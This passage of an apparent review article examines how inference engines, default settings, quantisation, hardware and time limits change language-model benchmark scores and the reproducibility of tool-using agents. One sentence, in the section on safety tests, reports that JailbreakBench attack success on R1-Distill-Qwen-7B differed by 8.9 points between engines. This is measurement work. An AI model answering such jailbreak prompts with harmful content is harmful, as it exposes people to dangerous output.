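A default can also come from the model's own files. According to vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, one older version of vLLM ignored the sampling settings that came with a model unless the user set an option to "auto". Ollama 0.17.5 fixed a bug in which Qwen 3.5 models repeated themselves because a penalty was missing. According to the changelog, which the account Package Updates reposted on the Cloudron forum, users may have to download the models again. If only one of two people downloaded a model again, they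 could have different settings despite using the same engine version and model name.

A difference in settings is easy to mistake for rounding. *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, a post on vLLM's forum, reports two different answers within 15 tokens from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in FP32. The reply, apparently from a bot, attributed this to kernels, batching and numerical precision. But if rounding changed answers at the rate Cooper and colleagues' FP32 measurements imply for a change of card, two answers that short would differ only about once in 70,000 cases.

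Judging from the code, a difference in repetition penalty is a likelier cause. The user turned the penalty off in vLLM but did not set it in transformers, which uses any penalty in the model's settings file. The answers also diverge where a penalty would matter. After "feelings", vLLM continued with a comma, which had already appeared in the sentence, and transformers continued with "or".

### Caching, graphs and ties

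Even with the same prompt and settings, the engines calculate differently. The next table gives the range of changes across the models and engines tested.

| Change | Engines | GSM8K (points) | GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching off | llama.cpp, Ollama, SGLang, vLLM | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| CUDA graphs off | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| Ties broken as in PyTorch | LMDeploy | −0.45 to +0.08 | −3.54 to 0 |

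Four of the five engines use prefix caching by default, which reuses results from earlier prompts. The engine then processes only the new part of the prompt, and processing a smaller piece can change the order in which it adds numbers. An answer can therefore depend on which questions came earlier, even if the engine handles one question at a time.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of operations that the graphics card replays as a unit, which saves the time of launching each one separately. Turning the graphs off left SGLang's GSM8K scores unchanged for all three models, although some individual answers changed.

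LMDeploy treats exact ties differently from PyTorch, the library that transformers runs on. When two tokens tie for the highest FP16 logit, PyTorch takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches for the top token with parallel threads, so its choice depends on their timing. FP16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.016 apart, and Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that the top two logits are closer than that at about 0.16% of positions. About half of those pairs would round to the same number, producing roughly one tie in 1,300 tokens, so a long reasoning answer could contain several.

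R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores on LMDeploy were the same with all twelve seeds, so the race did not make them vary. Yet patching the tie rule lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Evidently the race can resolve the same way every time, and it then affects scores as a fixed setting would.

llama.cpp and Ollama also add up intermediate products in FP32, but the researchers did not measure the effect of this separately. They compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found no single layer that went wrong. Small differences built up through the network until they changed a token.

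None of these numerical features consistently raised or lowered scores. The largest changes, +3.54 and −3.54 points, both occurred with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond. Two sampled runs of a similar model would typically differ by 3 to 4.5 points on that test, so these changes are not evidence that one way of calculating is better. By contrast, removing the start token or the penalty never lowered a score in these tests.

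### When the order of models changed

Five engines and four benchmarks give 20 rankings of the five models, and 19 of them matched the ranking from transformers on the same benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3 4B led R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by five questions with transformers (35.86% to 33.33%) but trailed it by one question with LMDeploy.

This stability is weak evidence about models with similar scores, because most of the models tested were far apart. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 16.6 points on GSM8K with Ollama, but its rank did not change because it was already last. Each ranking also used a single engine for all models, while someone who copies a baseline from another paper may be mixing engines. Llama 3.1 8B beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on every engine, but its 74.30% with Ollama is below R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 78.47% with transformers. Pape and colleagues therefore advise rerunning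 a baseline on the same engine when its authors did not report which engine they used.

The researchers repeated the GSM8K comparison under other conditions. On L40 cards, the largest gap was 17.2 points, and every engine's scores for both models tested stayed within a point of their H100 values. With four requests at a time, the gap was 0.22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.55 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This test left out llama.cpp and Ollama. The larger gap came from LMDeploy, which presumably still added the extra start token.

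At a temperature of 0.7, the gaps between engines were nearly the same as under greedy decoding. The authors take this as proof that greedy decoding does not cause the differences. That conclusion holds for the large gaps, since a penalty or an extra token also affects sampled answers. It is weaker for the numerical differences, which may only add to sampling noise and average out over several runs.

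The choice of engine can also affect safety tests. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to get harmful answers, the attack success rate on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 8.9 points between engines.

Evaluators could avoid these differences if they all used transformers, but it is slow. It generated 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, while SGLang generated 137.

### What four-bit weights change

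Pape and colleagues gave every engine FP16 weights, but llama.cpp and Ollama users often run quantised files. An evaluator who compares an Ollama score with a vLLM score may therefore be comparing different weights as well as different engines.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The simplest format in llama.cpp, Q4_0, divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a scale for each block. Each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, which the engine multiplies by the scale when it needs the weight. Suppose a block contains these four weights and has a scale of 0.05:

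| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Stored number | Weight after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 |
| −0.21 | −4.2 | −4 | −0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.15 |

Near 0.13, the FP16 format has steps of 0.00012, about 400 times finer. One very large weight also makes all the others in its block less precise. If the first weight were −4.0, the scale would have to be 0.5 and the other three would all round to 0. Smaller blocks limit how many weights are affected but need more scales. A Q4_0 block uses 32 × 4 bits for the weights and 16 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per weight, so a model with eight billion weights takes 4.5 GB instead of the 16 GB it needs in FP16.

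Other common formats spend the bits differently:

- Q4_K_M, also from llama.cpp, gives each block an offset as well as a scale, so the 16 values need not be centred on zero. It stores the scales and offsets compactly in groups of eight blocks and keeps some sensitive layers at about six bits.
- GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence. After each step it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, using sample texts to estimate how much each weight matters.
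- AWQ uses sample texts to find the inputs with the largest values. It scales up the weights that multiply those inputs before rounding, so that they lose less precision, and scales the inputs down to match.

These sample texts are the calibration data that can make two files with the same "four-bit" label differ.

The weights are rounded once, when someone makes the model file. Every later run has the same rounding errors, so repeating the evaluation cannot reveal them. Changing the temperature or seed does not alter the stored weights.

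Measured losses in average score are often small. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* and found almost no loss with eight-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and a loss of 1% to 3% with eight-bit integers. Four-bit weights did about as well as the eight-bit formats when the other numbers in the calculation stayed at 16 bits. Roig (2026) found larger losses with FP8. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the FP8 version of Qwen3 235B scored lower than the ordinary version by 1.3 points on the H200 and 2.0 points on the MI300X. Both comparisons used the same kind of document questions, so they don't show that FP8 lowers scores this much on other tasks.

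A quantised model can have a similar average score to the original and still give different answers. Cankaya's 2026 ranking of what changes a model's outputs put number format and quantisation first. Du and colleagues saw marks change even between BF16 and FP16, and four-bit rounding is far coarser than either. An evaluator who uses a quantised file should therefore name it in the result and not present the score as that of the original model.

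### What 9,018 papers recorded

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers published at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 to find out how often researchers report such details. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 9,018 papers in which researchers had run open models on text tasks. They then searched these papers with the same model for code links and engine names, and checked the GitHub repositories for files that list the required software.

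| What a reader can find | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, with a list of required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code on GitHub, without such a list | 1,778 | 20% |
| A code or project link outside GitHub, not inspected | 663 | 7% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no named engine | 1,717 | 19% |

The fourth and fifth rows include 460 papers whose repositories were empty, had been deleted or contained only documentation. Among the papers with no code link, 36% named their engine, most often transformers.

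The paper's abstract claims that authors rarely report the inference stack, which is somewhat stronger than these figures support. More than half of the papers provide either a software list or the engine's name, but neither is enough to repeat a run. A software list may omit version numbers and seldom records the graphics card or the options used to start the engine. The engine's name alone would not have revealed Ollama's penalty.

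The counts are also approximate. The researchers checked 50 papers at each stage by hand and agreed with 88% of the language model's decisions about which papers to include, 96% of those about code and 94% of those about engines. Some of the missed papers mentioned their use of a model only in an appendix.

Code shared with a paper does not always run. Baltes and colleagues cite an examination of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and provided their materials. Only five of these were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Using a local model prevents a provider from changing it, but a study's materials can still be missing files.

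There are so many inference engines that it is hard to guess which one an author used. Pape and colleagues counted 200 in January 2026, including 121 that run on the user's own hardware. Developers had stopped updating 43 of the 121, so a future reader may also have trouble installing the right one.

### What to record for the next person

For self-hosted models, the researchers ask authors to report the engine and its version, the exact model file and its precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, how they handled the prompt template and any relevant optimisations. The table also lists the details that changed scores in Verma's tests and the other studies of local evaluation.

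| Record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model file name, checksum, number format and quantisation method | Another team tests different weights under the same name |
| Engine, version and all start-up options | A default changes, as Ollama's repetition penalty did |
| The token numbers of one complete prompt, as the engine received them | An extra start token lowers the score by up to 8.3 points |
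| Every sampling setting, including penalties and the order of the filters | A penalty of 1.1 lowers the score by up to 11.7 points |
| Context size and output limit | The engine cuts off answers before they are finished |
| Worked examples and their order, extraction rule and any judge model | The second team runs a different test |
| Card type, number of cards, driver, batch size and caching | Long answers diverge, and small tests move by several points |
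| Number of runs, seeds and standard deviation | Readers cannot tell a real difference from run noise |
| The full answer and the mark for every question | Readers cannot make paired comparisons |

A container preserves most of the software by packaging the engine with its libraries. A script that states every setting prevents the engine from using its own defaults. The graphics card and its driver need to be recorded separately because a container does not include them. Baltes and colleagues also ask authors to publish the model's inputs and outputs, and to describe the whole system around the model as well as the model itself.

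The information in the third row of the table can reveal a mistake that would not show up in a copy of the template. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, the template was correct, but Ollama added the extra token afterwards. An evaluator can often find such a token by comparing the engine's reported prompt token count with the count from the model's own tokenizer.

The researchers also advise choosing the engine before seeing any results. If the scores of six equally good engines vary as much as those of sampled runs, picking the best one would raise the GPQA Diamond score by about 3 to 4 points through luck alone. For leaderboards, they suggest testing each model on both a reference engine and a fast one, if the budget allows, and publishing the difference in scores.

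### Why the marks for each question matter

When running R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Ollama and transformers gave different final answers on 361 of the GSM8K questions (27.4%), but their scores differed by 219 questions. The number of answers that changed can't be worked out from the two average scores alone.

The marks also allow a sharper test of whether a new engine or a quantised file has made a model worse. McNemar's test looks only at questions whose marks changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went the other way. If the change favors neither direction, b and c should differ only as much as the heads and tails of a fair coin, which gives:

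z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For Ollama and transformers, b − c is 219. A mark changes only if the answer does, so at most 361 marks changed, and z is at least 219 / √361, or 11.5. A difference that large did not come from occasional near-ties.

The test is more useful for small differences. Suppose a four-bit model answers 1,319 questions, getting 41 wrong that the original model got right and 25 right that the original got wrong. The score falls by 1.2 points, and z is (41 − 25) / √(41 + 25), or 1.97, just past the threshold. With only the two averages, both around 85%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the drop would look like noise. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which Pape and colleagues cite on this point, uses paired tests to detect such degradation.

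Under greedy decoding on a fixed setup, one run of each version is enough for this test, although the result may not hold under sampling. With sampled answers, the evaluator needs a paired comparison of averages over several runs. The full answers help the evaluator find the cause. If most of the wrong answers stop in mid-sentence, the output limit is a likely cause. If they go wrong where a number should repeat, the likely cause is a penalty on repeated tokens. For GSM8K, all 1,319 answers total about 400,000 tokens, or roughly 2 MB of text, per run.

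## Tool-using agents tested on local machines

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it writes a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query, and a program called the harness executes the call and adds the result to the prompt. Everything that makes single answers vary also affects agents, and working in steps adds more sources of variation. The engine has to recognise the tool call in the model's text, and the tool's output depends on the call, so once two runs begin to differ, they soon work from different information.

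Small differences in reliability also build up over many tool calls. If a task takes 30 calls and any malformed call ends it, an agent that writes 99% of its calls correctly finishes 74% of the time, compared with 55% for one that writes 98% correctly. The effect is usually smaller in practice because agents can often recover from a bad call.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B that diverged at temperature 0. The task was to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". In the "search" run, the agent looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the "check" run, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

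In one study, researchers ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For the two models that ran locally in vLLM, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0. Temperature 0 clearly did not make the scores repeatable, though ten runs are too few to show that it made them noisier. It also lowered the score of one of these two models, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

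### Fifty clinical tasks, five runs each

*Same Patient, Different Order* compares agents' actions, which a success score doesn't record. It uses MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads real patient records with identifying details removed and files orders such as blood tests, prescriptions and referrals. The researchers took 50 tasks from the five task families that can involve an order. They ran Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in Ollama with four-bit weights. Each model attempted every task five times at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

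The table covers only tasks in which the agent filed an order in at least one of its five runs, since orders can't differ between runs if none were filed.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs filed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
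| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the mark did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

Across the four columns, orders differed between runs in 67 cases. In 38 of them, all five runs got the same benchmark mark, so the agent would have looked perfectly consistent even with repeated scoring. In the other 29, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others, which could not be seen from the benchmark's usual single attempt.

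Some of the differences would matter in a hospital. In one task, Llama recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways: as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, as 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and as 77 under the diastolic code. Orders also went to two different addresses on the record server. When the researchers sent the same order to both, the server accepted it at one address and rejected it at the other. The agent had no way to detect the rejection, because MedAgentBench never executes orders and reports success for any it can parse.

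The study does not show that capable agents behave this way. Of the 38 cases with a constant mark, 36 failed in all five runs, and in the two that passed, the runs differed only in the wording of a label. No agent passed a task every time while changing what it ordered. A rerun of Qwen at 0.7 with eight-bit weights suggests that quantisation affects the kind of failure more than its frequency. Orders differed in 12 of 22 tasks, compared with 10 of 20 before, but no orders went to different addresses, and the number of tasks with a missing order rose from 4 to 12.

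The last row of the table is the best one to compare with other studies. As with answer-change rates, more runs raise the chance of seeing at least one difference but don't change the expected share of differing pairs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) made a similar comparison outside medicine, running six hosted models ten times on each of 19 office tasks at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools. Model-task combinations with more consistent tool order succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Agreement in the arguments did not predict success, which need not conflict with the clinical results, because a search query can be reworded and work equally well, unlike a dose.

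Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring those steps. But the tasks took only two or three tool calls on average, so most steps were among the first two. The clinical runs, which could last eight turns, are better evidence that agents diverge early. In 129 of the 162 cases where runs differed, the difference began with the agent's first message.

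### The reason for avoiding temperature 0

MedAgentBench itself uses temperature 0. The clinical researchers avoided that setting because their greedy test requests had returned identical outputs when sent one at a time. They concluded that a study at temperature 0 "would measure nothing here".

The argument is plausible, because a whole run will repeat if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and the record server always gives the same reply to the same query. However, the test used single prompts. In a complete agent run, the prompt grows at every step and the engine can reuse cached results from earlier steps. Pape and colleagues found that such caching can change an answer. Running the 50 tasks twice at temperature 0 would have settled the question with 100 runs per model.

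Greedy runs would also have been useful for showing which orders each model files under the benchmark's official setting. Repeating them while the machine handled other requests could have shown how often batching changes an order. Other requests had changed the wording of some test answers, but in the example the researchers describe, all three versions recommended the same action.

The runs at temperature 0.05 give a rough idea of how a greedy agent might behave on different hardware, because at that temperature the choice of token is random only when the top candidates are nearly tied. The engine picks the second token 12% of the time if the top two logits differ by 0.1, but almost never if they differ by 0.5. Cooper and colleagues' measurements of near-ties imply that two runs at 0.05 would choose different tokens at about 0.5% of positions, compared with about 0.3% for a greedy BF16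 model moved to another type of graphics card. A change of card might therefore alter orders somewhat less often than the 8% and 33% of run pairs in the table. This is only a rough estimate, because Cooper and colleagues measured other models in another number format.

### When the engine refuses a tool call

A harness usually sends the list of available tools in a separate field of the request. The engine inserts their descriptions into the prompt using the model's template. After the model answers, the engine looks for a tool call in the text and returns it in structured form. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that engines handle both steps differently, and that these differences can look like a weakness of the model.

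One study tested nine small local models in Ollama on a task that needs several tool calls. Ollama refused every request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before the model ran, because it did not list them as supporting tools. After its retries failed, the harness saved an error message as if the model had written it. Anyone who counted valid tool calls in the transcripts would have scored these models at 0%.

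The next table shows what happened to the same request in four engines with their default settings.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Plain text | Plain text | Refused | Plain text |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | Plain text | Refused | Plain text |
| Gemma-3-270m | Refused | Plain text | Not tested | Not tested |

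Phi-3 and Gemma-3 responded once the researchers loaded the same weights in llama.cpp. This proves that the refusal came from Ollama, but it doesn't show that the models use tools well. vLLM rejected the request for both models tested, Qwen and Phi-3, until the researchers started it with two extra options. It still returned no structured calls, because Qwen put its call in a code block that the parser missed and Phi-3 produced ordinary prose.

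The wording of the prompt also mattered for models that Ollama accepted. Tang and Zheng added a written list of tools and an exact format for calls, first alongside the tools field and then in place of it. The table gives the percentage of turns with a valid call, averaged over eight episodes (attempts at the task).

| Model | Tools field only | Field and written list | Written list only |
|---|---|---|---|
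| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | – | 38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Refused | – | 100 |

Llama-3.2-3B ties with the much larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B when the harness uses only the tools field, but scores less than half as much when the harness uses only the written list. Llama has built-in support for structured calls, which the written list does not use. Gemma-3-4B failed to respond in about half of its turns, and its 100% counts only the turns in which it answered.

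With output restricted to a fixed format and the available tool names, each of the nine models produced a valid tool call in all eight single-step trials. But the restriction also prevented the models from ending the task, and the weaker ones kept calling tools for 600 to 900 turns.

Tang and Zheng say that the refusals, the differences between engines, and the benefit of the written list should repeat exactly with the same version of Ollama (0.30.8). The refusals will repeat, because Ollama decides whether to refuse before the model generates anything, and they recurred on two further tasks. But the benefit of the written list was measured from eight sampled episodes per model at temperature 1, so a second team can expect at most an effect in the same direction, not the same percentages.

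### Memory, processor and time limits

Agents that write and run programs also depend on the machine that runs those programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each specify an amount of memory and processor time. With strict enforcement, the system shut down any task that exceeded its limits even briefly, and 5.8% of runs ended in such infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1%, and removing them reduced it to 0.5%.

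Tripling the strict limits changed the score by less than 2 points, which could be noise (p = 0.40). The change was small because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Without limits, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limits. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that were otherwise impossible. For one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

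Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with five times the baseline memory, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply a variance of roughly 0.06 to 0.11 between runs of the same problem for typical agents on tasks of this kind. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.7 to 1.0 points, so the evidence that extra memory raises SWE-bench scores is weak.

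Time limits can matter more than memory. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 hosted models five times on Terminal-Bench 2 with the usual limits, then five times without memory limits or time limits for the agent. They summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points, but their tables show a wider range:

| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
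|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below its coding version with the limits and 1 point above it without them. Part of that reversal may be noise, since the comparison used 89 tasks and five runs, but limits that lower one model's score by 12 points and another's by less than one can plausibly change a ranking.

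The harness can also use up the available time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. More than half of all failed runs in its tests had timed out.

On a local machine, the evaluator's choices affect how fast the model answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) served Qwen3-8B with vLLM on one graphics card and set a deadline of 45 seconds for each decision. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers that involved reasoning arrived in time. With 56 requests, only 1.4% did, although the card produced three times as many tokens in total. An evaluator who runs more tasks at once to finish sooner can therefore lower an agent's score far more than rounding differences would. Deterministic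 inference can also cause missed deadlines, because it often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times slower.

Limiting steps or tokens instead of time avoids this dependence on speed. Evaluators can also set a generous time limit and record when each run finishes. *AlphaDiana* (2026) uses such records to rescore the same runs under 17 shorter limits, counting correct answers as wrong if they came too late. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, which the strongest models rarely or never exceed. Its maintainers require new runs whenever they change the resources.

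Tasks can also change while the agent and the machine stay the same. While preparing version 2.1 of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks that relied on outside resources that had since changed. To prevent this, an evaluator who stores the model's weights locally would also need to keep copies of any packages and web pages the tasks use.

The score also depends on how evaluators treat interrupted runs. If 5.8% of runs crash and the agent scores 60% with crashes counted as failures, excluding the crashed runs raises the score to 63.7%. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever its cause. If evaluators report the number of refused requests, crashes and timeouts next to the score, readers can calculate it either way.

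### What counts as a repetition

Every step in an agent run depends on the steps before it, so 40 tool calls from one run are not 40 independent results. Tang and Zheng's smallest Qwen model, using only the written list, made valid calls in 85% of all turns, but its average rate per episode was 34%. Seven of the eight episodes failed within two turns, while one repeated valid calls for 41 turns and supplied most of the data. Each attempt at a task, however many steps it takes, should therefore give one result, such as a pass, a score or the share of valid calls.

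In Tang and Zheng's study, each of the eight seeds selects a different version of the task. The seeds don't control the random generator that picks tokens, so rerunning the same seed would produce a different episode. The model attempted each version once at temperature 1, so the results can't separate differences in difficulty between versions from random variation between runs. The paper's 95% interval of 9% to 59% for the smallest Qwen model describes uncertainty about similar versions of this task, not how much the model varies on any one of them.

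In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the seed also controls nothing, but every run attempts the same task, so the runs are true repetitions. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers ran each of six combinations of agent and open-weight model 52 times. The starting program scored 0.7148. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, while the averages of the six combinations were only 0.0095 apart. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. The models ran on hosted services, so some of the variation may have come from the provider.

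The number of tasks and the number of runs per task determine what each study can measure:

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task | What the runs can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Zheng | 8 versions of one task | 1 | Average over similar versions, but not run noise |
| *Same Patient, Different Order* | 50, in 5 families | 5 | Run noise, and differences between tasks |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | Run noise, and differences between tasks |
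| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 1 | 52 | Run noise on that task only |

When a benchmark has many tasks, one pass through all of them counts as one run, and the usual variance formula applies with no term for steps. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap between two agents requires 9 runs of each, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point gap requires 36.

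An agent's overall score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that the overall scores from five runs of a self-hosted GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet half of the test cases (16 of 32) passed in some runs and failed in others, though the paper calls these a small set of unstable points.

Related tasks, like related steps, should not be treated as independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates scenarios, the tasks within them, and repeated attempts at each task. In the clinical study, Qwen's orders at temperature 0.7 differed in 10 of 20 tasks, with a 95% interval of 30% to 70% if the tasks are independent. But the tasks came from two families, and orders differed in every task of one family and in none of the other. When the researchers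 resampled whole families, the interval ran from 0% to 100%.
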